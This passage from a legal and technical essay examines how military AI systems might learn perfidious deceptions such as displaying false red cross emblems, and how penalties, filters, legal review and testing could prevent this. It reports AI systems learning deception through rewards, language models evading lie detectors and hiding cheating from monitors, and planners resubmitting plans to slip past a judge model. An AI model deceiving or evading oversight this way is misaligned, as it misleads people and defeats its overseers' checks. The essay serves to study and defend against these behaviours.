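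Convicting the developers may still be difficult. The International Criminal Court requires that the conduct took place in the context of an armed conflict and that the perpetrator was aware of the facts that established one. Developers who finished their work in peacetime could argue that there was no war when they acted, and a prosecutor would have to connect them to the later use, perhaps as accomplices. If they worked for a private company and hid the trick from the army, it is also doubtful that their intent counts as the state's. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the conduct of private people is the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and the army had not instructed them to do this.

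If testers saw the trucks show a red cross on nearly every simulated approach, an officer who saw that result and still approved them for the field knew that they would use the emblem and that somebody could die. That knowledge is enough for the crime of misusing the emblem, and arguably for treacherous killing.

A rarer fault is more difficult. Suppose the cross appeared in 1 of every 100 simulated approaches. On any one trip, the officer can honestly expect it not to appear. But if the army plans 500 approaches, and each carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one red cross is

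1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The officer is therefore almost certain that the fleet will misuse the emblem at least once, but thinks it unlikely on any given approach. If criminal intent must relate to a specific attack, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz says, the officer has only been reckless about each of the 500 approaches. It seems fairer to consider the whole plan, because the officer made a single decision about all of them, but a court bound to construe crimes strictly might refuse to do so.

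Different people may also each know only part of the facts. The testers might know about the red crosses but not where the trucks will go, while the commander knows the route but has not read the test report. Perhaps nobody knows enough to be guilty, but the state is still responsible for the misuse of the emblem, regardless of who knew about it.

If nobody foresaw the deception, the state has still misused the emblem, but it has probably not committed perfidy, and no person has committed a crime. An officer who skipped an obvious check might face military discipline. The claim that nobody foresaw it becomes harder to believe as warnings accumulate. Kwik and Wiese wrote their 2025 article partly to warn armies and engineers that a system might discover this trick. An officer who has read such a warning and still fields software with full control of the panels is closer to recklessness than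 to innocent surprise. But the test under the Rome Statute is what the officer actually knew, and a published article does not prove that anyone in the army had read it.

### Once the commander knows

The morning after the shooting, the commander watches a recording from the truck and sees the red cross. If nobody foresaw this, the first three deaths remain unpunished. Later deaths could be punished, because a commander who sends the trucks out again with the panels working knows that they are likely to show the red cross again and that somebody could die as a result.

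The commander's reason then matters for the more serious charge. If the trucks go out again because the trick works, the commander has adopted the software's deception as a plan and now has the intent to betray that was missing the day before. If they go out because front-line troops are running out of ammunition, the commander may regret the trick but still be practically certain that it will happen again. In that case, the emblem charge is safer. Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to prevent and report breaches by people under their control.

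After one incident, the commander knows that every truck running the same software is likely to do the same thing. How far that knowledge extends after a repair is less clear. Suppose engineers stop the software from displaying the red cross, and a week later a truck displays the letters "UN". The commander did not know about that particular sign, but did know that the software searches for markings that make guards hold their fire. Sending out the trucks after such a narrow repair is reckless. Whether the commander also acted with knowledge depends on how likely a second trick was and what the engineers said about it.

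The state's responsibility can also change after the event. If the first truck belonged to a private group of volunteers, its conduct might not be attributable to the state. But the International Law Commission treats conduct as a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it. If the defence ministry not only published the video with approval but also claimed the operation as its own, the state could become responsible for a deception it had neither ordered nor known about.

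### Proving that it was an accident

All three versions look the same from the checkpoint. A state that designed the deception can therefore claim that the system learned it by accident, as White, Kwik and Velenczei warn. They write that checking such a claim will probably require forensic access to the system, a technical understanding of what it can do, and knowledge of earlier design choices.

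A reward setting that gave the system a bonus for passing as an ambulance would come close to proving that its developers intended the deception. A reward for arriving undamaged is much weaker evidence, because it can produce the deception by itself, and a developer who knows this and wants the deception can leave the reward unchanged. Changes to the settings may be more revealing than their final values. If engineers once penalised the use of emblems and somebody later removed the penalty, that person will have to explain why. The simulator can also provide evidence. Developers may program simulated guards to spare ambulances for innocent reasons, such as realism, but they then know that the system will be rewarded for looking like an ambulance.

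Training records can show when the behaviour appeared. Developers usually save copies of a policy during training, and an investigator could run each copy through the same simulated checkpoint and count how often it uses the red cross emblem. If the developers trained several policies that performed equally well and chose the only one that used the emblem, chance is a less convincing explanation. Test reports, fault reports and messages can show who noticed the behaviour. If the system includes a language model, the trick may appear in its written reasoning, though that text does not always reliably show how the model reached its decision.

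The truck's logs can show what the panels displayed, what the sensors detected, when the gun fired and whether anyone received an alert. They are the best evidence of what a commander knew after the first incident. But a truck that has lost its radio link may transmit nothing, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that on jammed missions it becomes impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike.

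The enemy usually has only the wreckage. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators could tell that the drone had a computer and no link to an operator, which showed how it flew but not what its makers intended. If the enemy recovered a working copy of the policy from a captured truck, its engineers could replay the checkpoint and apply the causal test to find out what the red cross was for. They still could not tell whether anyone on the other side had noticed it, because that evidence is in the developer's files and the army's e-mail.

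A criminal court can convict without a confession because it may infer intent and knowledge from the facts and circumstances. But it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a state that deletes its training records may leave enough doubt to protect everyone involved. Claiming that no one intended the deception does little to answer a charge that the state itself misused the red cross, because the misuse is a breach even if the software learned it by accident. Perfidy depends on intent, so an army that was surprised by its software has good reason to keep the records, which may be the only way to prove that it did not plan the deception.

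## Building the prohibitions into the system

If a truck shows a false red cross and someone dies as a result, the courts may find nobody to punish, and the state that sent the truck may hold the only records that explain what happened. It would be better if the truck could not show a red cross at all. Engineers can build in such a limit in several ways, from a penalty in the reward function to a second AI model that reads every plan. They cannot rely on a watchful operator instead, because, as the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) points out, a cyber-defence agent may exploit a protected symbol before its operator realises what has happened.

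### What a penalty does

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A cyber-defence agent protects a military server and is rewarded in training for keeping successful attacks low. Out of every 100 attempted attacks, 40 succeed if the server has no disguise, 25 if it poses as a company, and 5 if it poses as a relief agency and displays a red cross. Posing as a company is probably lawful, but using the red cross this way is not. Without any restriction, the agent learns to pose as a relief agency because that disguise prevents the most successful attacks.

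Suppose the engineers now penalise the red cross. An automatic inspector checks the decoys once in every 100 attacks and notices a red cross half the time. Whenever it does, it adds a penalty *P* to the score, which training tries to keep low. On average, the agency disguise then scores 5 + *P*/2 and the company disguise still scores 25. The agent gives up the red cross only if

5 + *P*/2 > 25, which means *P* > 40.

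| Disguise | No penalty | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Company | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Relief agency | 5 | 20 | 30 |

An agent trained with a penalty of 30 still displays the red cross all the time, because the penalty has to exceed the advantage of the disguise divided by the chance of detection, here 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. If the inspector notices only one red cross in ten, the penalty must exceed 200. The threshold also changes when the enemy adapts. If attackers learn to recognize false companies, so that 35 attacks succeed against that disguise, the advantage of the red cross grows to 30 and the threshold rises to 60. An agent that keeps learning in the field with a penalty of 50 will then go back to the red cross.

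In simulation, engineers can largely solve the detection problem for a known emblem. The simulator records everything the decoys display, so an inspector that reads the record will catch every use of the emblem. Detection is much harder when someone has to judge whether a message is misleading, and an agent penalized only when caught may learn to avoid getting caught.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this on language models. They built about 65,000 example conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply conceals an incident in the log. A lie detector used the model's internal activity to flag suspected lies. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned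 −1. If the detector catches a share *d* of the lies, lying earns 2 − 3*d* on average, which is more than honesty earns when *d* is below one third.

Some models trained this way learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Others became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because training kept them close to an honest starting model. The evasive models had learned by trial and error on their own answers, a method armies value because it finds new tactics. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers deceived less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The experiment used fairly small models and simulated human judges, but it directly tested what happens when punishment depends on detection.

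False alarms cause the opposite problem. A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), describes a variant that distorts what the model learns by penalising every flagged reply, including truthful ones flagged by mistake. Similarly, if an inspector mistook ordinary decoys for false ambulances, a military system would learn to avoid lawful ruses.

### Setting a limit instead

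Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong way to enforce a requirement that allows no exceptions. They recommend constrained training, in which engineers state the limit and the training program adjusts the penalty until the system meets it. In the simplest version, the penalty starts at zero, rises while the system is over the limit and falls when the system is well within it.

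In one of their examples, an engineer wants to make cos *x* as small as possible, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The best choice is the *x* whose sine equals the limit. But if the engineer instead minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x* for a fixed penalty *c*, the answer is always at one end of the range. If *c* is below 1, the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, the answer is 0, which meets the limit but makes cos *x* as large as possible.

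The disguise example behaves the same way, since the agent always uses the red cross if the penalty is below 40 and never does if it is above. A total ban requires "never", so this objection matters less for protected signs than for a requirement such as a memory budget. Two of their other objections matter more. The first is that engineers don't know the threshold in advance. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues describe, finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. The second is that anyone can weaken a penalty while appearing only to tune the software. An investigator can check whether a system meets a written limit of zero red crosses, but a penalty of 50 sets no limit to check.

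The limit has to be zero. If the engineers let the agent display the red cross 1% of the time, it will use the whole allowance, because that lowers the average number of successful attacks from 25 to 24.8. Many constrained methods work with such allowances. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget and blocks choices that would exceed it. Its guarantee covers the expected cost, an average over many attempts, and the guarantee's strength depends on how accurately a learned component predicts that cost. Limiting an average is sensible for engine wear, but Article 38 forbids every improper use of the red cross, however rare.

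Constrained training also controls only what the engineers measure. If the inspector misses half the red crosses, a limit of 1% on detected misuse permits 2% actual misuse. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data.

### Taking the option away

If the agent in the example cannot pose as a relief agency, it chooses the company disguise and 25 attacks succeed, and no one has to calculate a penalty. Engineers can leave the relief-agency disguise out of the design, for instance by giving the decoy software no template for it, or by painting a truck's sides instead of fitting them with electronic panels. If they can't leave it out, they can add an action filter.

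Researchers call such a filter a shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a module that rejects or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. If the agent chooses from a list, the filter removes the forbidden entries and the agent picks from the rest. If the action can vary smoothly, as a steering angle does, the filter may move it to the nearest safe value. This works for steering but works badly for emblems, because the permitted pattern nearest to a red cross may be an orange cross, which checkpoint guards could easily mistake for a red one.

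The training program must also learn from the action the system actually carried out. Suppose the agent proposes a red cross, the filter substitutes plain green, and the truck gets through. If training credits the red cross with that success, the agent will keep proposing it, and will display it as soon as the filter fails.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained with and without a filter in small simulated grid worlds. In one of them, the agent could slip into lava. Before training, software calculated the risk of every action in every situation. During training, the filter blocked any action whose risk exceeded a threshold, which was 1 in 100 for some agents and 1 in 1,000 for others. The filtered agents earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents. The unfiltered agents eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava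 throughout training, so a good score was not evidence of safe behaviour.

The software could calculate those risks because it had a model of the grid and an exact definition of an accident. Known protected signs are defined almost as exactly. The red cross, crescent and crystal have legal definitions, as do the UN emblem, the blue shield for cultural property and the codes for medical transports. If an agent has to request a decoy by name, a filter can block these signs almost perfectly. If the agent composes its own images, the filter has to recognise the signs in them and will sometimes make mistakes. The filter also has to run where the agent cannot alter it, which takes particular care with a cyber-defence agent whose job includes changing software settings.

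The idea of filtering a weapon's decisions is older than today's learning systems. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that sits between a robot's decision-making software and its weapon. Engineers would translate the law of war and the rules of engagement into formal prohibitions and obligations. The robot could fire only if the shot broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it.

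Arkin's governor checks lethal actions, so it would not stop a truck from displaying a red cross on the way to the checkpoint. But a governor could prevent the killing that turns this misuse of the emblem into perfidy. For example, it could lock the truck's gun while the panels show anything but approved camouflage, and for an hour afterwards. Leaving the gun off the truck would be simpler. Other troops could still exploit the guards' trust, but a person would have to decide to do so.

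### The disguise that is on no list

The agent in the example could also copy the relief agency's traffic pattern, meaning the size, timing and destinations of its messages, without using its name or emblem. Some attackers would recognise the pattern and leave the server alone, so only 8 attacks in 100 would succeed, compared with 25 under the company disguise. The agent would therefore choose to copy the pattern, and a filter that lists emblems would not block it.

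A penalty on the red cross gives a more misleading result. The agent now abandons the red cross once 5 + *P*/2 exceeds 8, so any penalty above 6 is enough. The engineers would see the red crosses disappear after a very small penalty and might conclude they had fixed the problem, although the server was still posing as a relief agency.

Engineers can reliably block a listed sign because they can recognise it without knowing anything about the enemy. Perfidy depends on what the enemy will believe about legal protection and on how the deceiver uses that belief. No list of signals can cover every case, because any signal can create a false belief in the right circumstances. Trucks, for example, can suggest that they are protected through their lights, their speed or the vehicles they travel with.

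The same signal can be lawful in one operation and unlawful in another. Copying the traffic probably breaks neither of the main bans if it only protects a server, but it could be perfidy if the operators exploit the attackers' trust to kill some of them. A filter that checks only the traffic cannot distinguish these cases.

No fixed list can cover even the visible signs. Most humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos, not the red cross, according to *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards. Customary law protects their hospitals too, if a combatant can reasonably understand what the logo means. A filter would need the logo of every such organisation, including new ones.

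The army can reverse the list and allow only approved disguises. If the approved company disguise includes a company's traffic pattern, the agent can no longer imitate the relief agency's. In the example, this raises the number of successful attacks from 8 to 25 in every 100. The army also gives up much of what it wanted from a learning system, since the agent can no longer invent a disguise. Approved actions can still combine into a forbidden deception, as when the convoy software learns to send trucks close behind aid vehicles. Engineers can add a rule about distance only after someone has noticed that trick.

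A change to the simulator could remove the incentive for tricks that nobody has listed. The agency disguise scores well only because the simulated attackers spare relief agencies. If engineers program the attackers to treat an agency like a company, both disguises score 25 and appearing protected gives no advantage, whichever signals the agent uses. Training would still not discourage use of the red cross, so the engineers would need a filter for it. The remedy also works only while the agent trains in the simulator. An agent that continues to learn in the field will meet real attackers who respect the law, and one built on a language model may already have picked up the idea from its training data.

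### Teaching the limits by example

In their Lieber Institute article, Kwik and Wiese propose adding a stage of supervised learning, in which the agent trains on examples that people have labelled. This would teach the agent which domains, signs and internet addresses it must not imitate, and leave it free to explore other defences. Kwik and Wiese admit that combining the two kinds of training is technically difficult, partly because a cyber-defence agent can observe and do so many different things that examples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

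Examples can help a network recognize forbidden deceptions that a list would miss. A network that has seen a few hundred false hospital sites labelled "forbidden" may also reject a false clinic that was not among them. But it learns only a tendency, which further reinforcement learning can weaken if a forbidden trick earns enough reward. It is safer to train a separate classifier on the examples, freeze its settings, and use it as the filter. The agent then cannot unlearn the limit, though it can still find disguises that the classifier wrongly accepts. Trial and error tends to find them, because a disguise that passes the classifier and also deters attackers earns more reward than one that the classifier blocks.

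### Giving a model the rules in words

A language model can work from the rule itself. Its instructions could include Articles 37 to 39, or a plain order never to make the enemy believe that the law protects a military target. That order covers emblems, copied traffic and flashing lights, as well as tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers call this aim legal alignment. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes it as designing AI agents that avoid unlawful conduct and fulfil their legal duties, and considers this already difficult with present agents. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and co-authors propose that agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. They base this on the law governing human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer wants. A convoy planner designed this way would refuse to use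 red crosses even if doing so would save the trucks.

Such a planner has to recognise what is illegal, and models vary widely in how well they do this. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for legal compliance, at 92%, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on equipment in the field, scored 31%. Larger models have appeared since, but a truck or drone that may lose its radio link has to carry its own model, and small models did badly. Refusal rates did not predict legal compliance, and Claude refused only 8.1% of requests. Models that more often identified the relevant legal constraints did comply more often.

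Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Those figures concern the choice of targets, usually a simpler legal question than what an enemy will infer from a disguise.

A system that can recognise a violation may still commit it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

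The wording of the instruction also matters. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) examines how to make AI systems follow both the letter and the spirit of the law, and finds that their legal reasoning is still too limited for this. A planner told to follow only the letter may leave off the protective emblem but still copy an ambulance's shape. If it is told to follow the spirit as well, it may reject disguises that states have never agreed to ban. An army can reasonably choose the stricter instruction as its own policy, since it loses only some marginal tricks. It also has to decide questions on which states disagree, such as whether its forces may capture people by perfidy, or the model will decide them itself.

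Engineers can separate planning from checking by having a second model judge each plan before anyone carries it out. The second model gets no reward when the mission succeeds, so it is less likely to approve a prohibited trick because it is useful. But it can judge a plan only from the information it receives. If a plan includes the instruction "use vehicle profile C at 06:40", the second model's input must include the facts that profile C resembles an ambulance and that an aid convoy leaves at 06:35.

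Repeated attempts weaken the check. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5% of unlawful plans, and the planner responds to each rejection by submitting a new version. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 unlawful versions gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An officer should therefore hear about the first rejection, and the planner should not get 19 more tries. Engineers should also be wary of using the judge's verdicts as a training reward. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment by Baker and co-authors in which training penalised a model when a monitor found a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. A planner trained against its judge could likewise learn to describe an unlawful plan in innocent terms.

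### An emblem that is hard to fake

All these methods restrain the side that deceives. The ICRC is instead trying to make one kind of false sign hard to produce. Its proposed digital emblem would mark the servers and networks of hospitals, armies' medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The ICRC chose the present design, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), through nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

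ADEM uses a digital signature because a painted red cross, or a picture of one on a website, is easy to copy. A hospital publishes a short statement naming its server as protected by law, and signs the statement with a secret key. A competent authority, such as a ministry of the hospital's own state, vouches for the hospital. An attacker's software can look up the statement and check that it is genuine. A cyber-defence agent would gain little by copying the statement onto a military server, because the statement names the hospital's server and the agent cannot sign a new one without a key.

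Fainchtein and colleagues also reason that attackers will check for the emblem only if they are confident that targets cannot fake it and that checking will not warn the target of an attack, so the check must be undetectable. A hospital must also be able to remove its emblem without trace, because in some wars a marked hospital is more likely to be attacked. There will be no central authority. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, compare this with the physical emblem, whose use each competent authority controls for itself. A dishonest state could therefore certify a military server, although the signature would be evidence against that state.

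If attackers trusted only signed emblems, copying a relief agency's logo or traffic would no longer deter them, and a learning agent would have no reason to try it. But many real clinics would have no digital emblem, because they lacked the money or skills to set one up or thought it too risky. The law protects these clinics anyway, so an attacker who respects it cannot treat every unsigned server as a target. As long as some attackers hesitate to attack an unsigned clinic, posing as one will still have some value.

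The design also depends on the honesty of whoever runs a marked network. Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) show in *Oblivious Digital Tokens* how a dishonest administrator could make a genuine emblem appear to cover other machines. The administrator could give a military server the hospital's internet address, or route the server's traffic through the hospital's computer so that attackers see only the hospital. A cyber-defence agent that controlled both machines could discover the second method without forging anything. This would be like putting a real ambulance at the head of an ammunition convoy. The simplest way for an army to prevent this is to keep such agents away from medical networks and their keys.

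Liskij and colleagues propose a technical remedy in which a protected chip in the marked computer proves that the emblem belongs to that machine. Their prototype adds about 144 milliseconds each time the computer opens an encrypted connection. However, attackers can verify the proof only after they have secretly got a program running on the computer, so an intruder would have to break into a hospital's computer before confirming that it was off limits.

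ADEM is still a prototype. Felix Linker, one of the researchers behind it, says in *The Digital Emblem Signaling Legal Protection in Cyberspace* that it was first tested with NATO during a military exercise in 2025. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) lists it among the innovations in an exercise with about 240 participants from 40 nations, but gives no results. Several national Red Cross societies have also tested it, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026).

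In Geneva on 9 July 2026, the ICRC opened a second phase of work on a digital emblem, which Swissinfo reports will take several years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) quotes the ICRC's director-general as saying no recognised digital emblem yet exists. Two international bodies still have to agree on technical standards, and states have to write the emblem into the law. They could amend the annex to Additional Protocol I that defines the flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel told Swissinfo that the existing rules against misuse would then apply fully to the digital emblem, including when an army uses it to shield military systems. Until then, it is uncertain whether a false digital signature counts as misuse of a protected sign.

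## Testing and legal review

An engineer may claim that a filter prevents the AI from ever displaying a false red cross, or that training has removed its incentive to do so. Someone else should check that claim before the system is deployed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I provides for such a check by requiring a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

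### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review a weapon's legality starts when a state begins to study the weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the state must keep the weapon off the battlefield if every use would be unlawful, and must attach conditions if only some uses would be. For example, reviewers could approve an armed supply truck with colour-changing panels only if the panels were locked to approved camouflage.

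The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. A standing committee, a single defence official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser can carry out the review. Buchan doubts that a field review would work for complex AI, because the commander and the lawyer may lack the technical knowledge and have no experts to ask. Reviewers must understand how the developers trained the system and what the test results mean, but they don't have to be engineers.

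Many states seem to ignore the Article 36 duty to review new weapons. More than 170 have joined the Protocol, but a 2019 count that Buchan quotes found fewer than 20 known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel review new weapons without having joined. The United States calls its reviews a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that all states must at least check a weapon before fielding it, because the Geneva Conventions require them to "ensure respect" for IHL. That check would cover the rules on deception, but if it takes place just before fielding, the AI has already been trained.

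Private companies have no duty under Article 36. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that a company can develop a weapon with its own money and need no review until a government becomes involved. Defence start-ups often build a product with private investment and then look for a military customer. The reward and the simulated enemy, which largely determine what deceptions the software learns, may be years old before a government lawyer sees them. Sari and Evans also complain that the British defence ministry's main guidance on military AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law.

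### Reviewing a weapon that invents methods

A reviewer can test an artillery shell and expect the next one to behave in much the same way, but software that learns may find a new tactic after the review. A "method of warfare" is a way of fighting, so if the software starts making a truck pass as an ambulance, that is arguably a new method that no lawyer has examined, and the state cannot review it without knowing about it.

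Reviewers should count whatever the software may do to get a convoy through as part of its normal use. A government might object that reviews concern only normal use and that showing a false red cross is misuse. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol does say that states need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon, and nobody would ban rifles because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with one. But the army did not issue the rifle for that purpose, whereas a truck that shows a red cross is doing the job the army bought it for, in the way its training rewarded.

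The review is much larger when the AI can invent its own deceptions. It is easier if engineers freeze the policy before the trucks go into service, because the reviewers then approve the same software that the army uses. A frozen policy can still do something new in situations the tests left out, and a language model can write a new plan without a change to its settings. If the policy keeps learning in the field, the army is soon using software that the reviewers never saw.

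Reviewers also cannot work out a neural network's tactics from its design. Buchan and Sari and Evans both describe such networks as "black boxes", whose developers cannot always explain why they produce a given output. So reviewers have to rely heavily on tests, which may or may not be enough on their own.

### What a review for deception would examine

A sensible first step is to list every signal the system can give. For the truck, these include its panels, lights, radio transmissions, sound, speed and route, and the vehicles it travels beside. Reviewers would compare each signal with the protected signs, then consider what several signals might suggest together. They should show samples to soldiers and run them through image classifiers, since a classifier may label a pattern as an ambulance even if it means nothing to a person.

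The training records show whether the software had the opportunity and the incentive to learn a forbidden disguise. It had the opportunity if it could display a red cross or something close to one, and the incentive if the simulated enemy spared ambulances. If the simulated enemy shot at everything, a clean record would be weak evidence that the system won't learn such a disguise later, when it goes on learning against real guards who obey the law.

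Testers also need scenarios in which perfidy would improve the software's chance of success. On an easy road a disguise adds little, so they have to make the lawful options worse. In the convoy example, ordinary trucks got through 70% of the time and false ambulances 95%. The testers could lower the rate for ordinary trucks to 50% and then to 20%, keep the rate for false ambulances at 95%, and note when the software begins to use false ambulances. If the engineers relied on a penalty, this would show roughly how large an advantage the penalty can outweigh.

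The testers should then repeat the runs in simulation with the action filter switched off. If the policy proposes displaying a red cross on every difficult journey, the reviewers will know that only the filter prevents this misuse and that a fault in the filter could allow it. For a language model that writes plans, an equivalent test is a scenario in which the mission is failing, an aid convoy is nearby and the commander is impatient. The testers must not suggest a disguise, because they would then learn only whether the model follows suggestions.

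Such tests can reveal that a behaviour exists, but not how often it would occur in service, because the testers deliberately pick the worst cases.

### When to review again

A weapon that passed review can fail after an update. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, proposed a new review for modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon finds and engages targets or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, asked the group to delete "significant" because the word could be read permissively. The threshold can also be hard to apply, because an engineer may not know that the trucks have learned a new disguise from a small change to the reward until someone tests the result.

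The same draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its "mission parameters" by itself, including through real-time machine learning. This would not necessarily stop a self-taught deception, because the truck's destination, timetable and permitted targets can stay the same while it learns to look like an ambulance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the Geneva talks, records concern about this wording on machine learning and about AI systems that receive continual updates.

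For deception, a better trigger for a new review would be any change that could make a new disguise possible or advantageous. New panels or a new radio can make one possible. A different enemy may make posing as an ambulance advantageous if its soldiers are more careful around ambulances than the last enemy's. A new reward, a retrained policy, a replacement language model or a repair after an incident could have either effect.

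A full legal review of every update would be too slow because, as Sari and Evans note, software already develops much faster than the traditional procurement cycle. An army could instead run a set of automatic deception tests on each version and have lawyers review it when a result changes or when the system gains a new signal. This only works if each version is tested before the trucks use it, so they should not learn on the road. They can send their recordings to a base, where engineers train and test a new version before releasing it.

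### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the trucks complete 10,000 test journeys without once misusing a protected sign. For now, assume that the journeys are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next, and representative of real use. If the true chance of a violation on each journey is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

If the true violation rate were 0.03%, a test campaign of this size would have about a 5% chance of finding no violations. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.03%. At that rate, a million journeys would still produce some 300 violations.

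A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests.

| Clean tests | Highest rate they leave open | Violations at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. The ban on misusing the red cross requires it to be zero, but no number of clean tests can prove that it is. Running many tests is still worthwhile. About 300 would give a 95% chance of exposing a trick that appears once in every 100 journeys, and an army would find it hard to justify skipping them.

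### Why the battlefield is harder

Test journeys are rarely independent. An army might reach 10,000 by building 100 scenarios and running each one 100 times. If the software nearly always reacts the same way to a given scenario, the repetitions add almost nothing. The army then has the equivalent of about 100 independent tests, and the highest rate it can't rule out is about 3%, a hundred times the figure for 10,000 independent journeys.

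The tests are not representative either, because the testers have to guess what the war will be like. Suppose the software shows a red cross only at checkpoints with a certain kind of scanner, and no test scenario includes one. All 10,000 tests will find no violation. If one real journey in five passes such a checkpoint, and the software shows the red cross on half of those journeys, one journey in ten will break the law. Running the same scenarios more times would never reveal this.

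The enemy makes the problem worse by deliberately changing its behaviour. It will replace scanners, move checkpoints and jam radio links, partly in response to the trucks. Sari and Evans warn that AI systems can fail badly outside their training conditions. The worry with deception is slightly different, because the system may work very well in new conditions by finding a trick it had no reason to use in the old ones.

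A fleet running the same software also makes the same mistake everywhere. Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 trucks, and each truck makes one journey a day. In the first fleet, each journey has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a false red cross. The fleet averages one a day, and the army will almost certainly notice within a week. In the second, nothing happens until an event, such as a new enemy scanner, triggers the deception in every truck at once. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each day, this fleet also averages one false red cross a day in the long run.

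But the chance that the second fleet gets through its first 100 days without a single one is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

After 100,000 journeys without a violation, someone who treated them as independent would conclude that the violation rate was below 0.003%, when it is really 0.1%. Then 1,000 trucks may display false red crosses on the same morning, and the enemy will have good reason to stop trusting any ambulance on that front.

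If trucks learn in the field and share what they learn, a trick that one truck finds can also spread to the others. An army can limit the damage by giving each new version to a few trucks first and by keeping a way to switch off the panels on all the others. Neither measure helps much if the trick stays hidden until the whole fleet has the update.

### Tests of language models

Drinkall's simulated crises show how language models can be tested against the law of war, and how much such testing leaves out. In each simulation, one model played all six anonymous nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in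 the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians, so hitting them may be lawful. The models did not differ significantly on those, but LLaMA was clearly worse than Gemini on civilian targets. The region made little difference. Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made the models look safer.

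Drinkall gives good reasons not to read these figures as predictions. Half of the listed actions involved force, which may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison. The sample is also small, so a model that made no civilian strike in 30 simulations could still, by the same arithmetic as for the trucks, make one in almost a tenth of future simulations. The models tested are also old by now.

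The tests measure targeting and don't record perfidy, such as pretending to surrender or hiding behind a protective emblem. A model could get a perfect score and still move its missiles forward in a fake ambulance. A test for perfidy would have to offer both lawful and unlawful deceptions and simulate an enemy who sometimes believes them.

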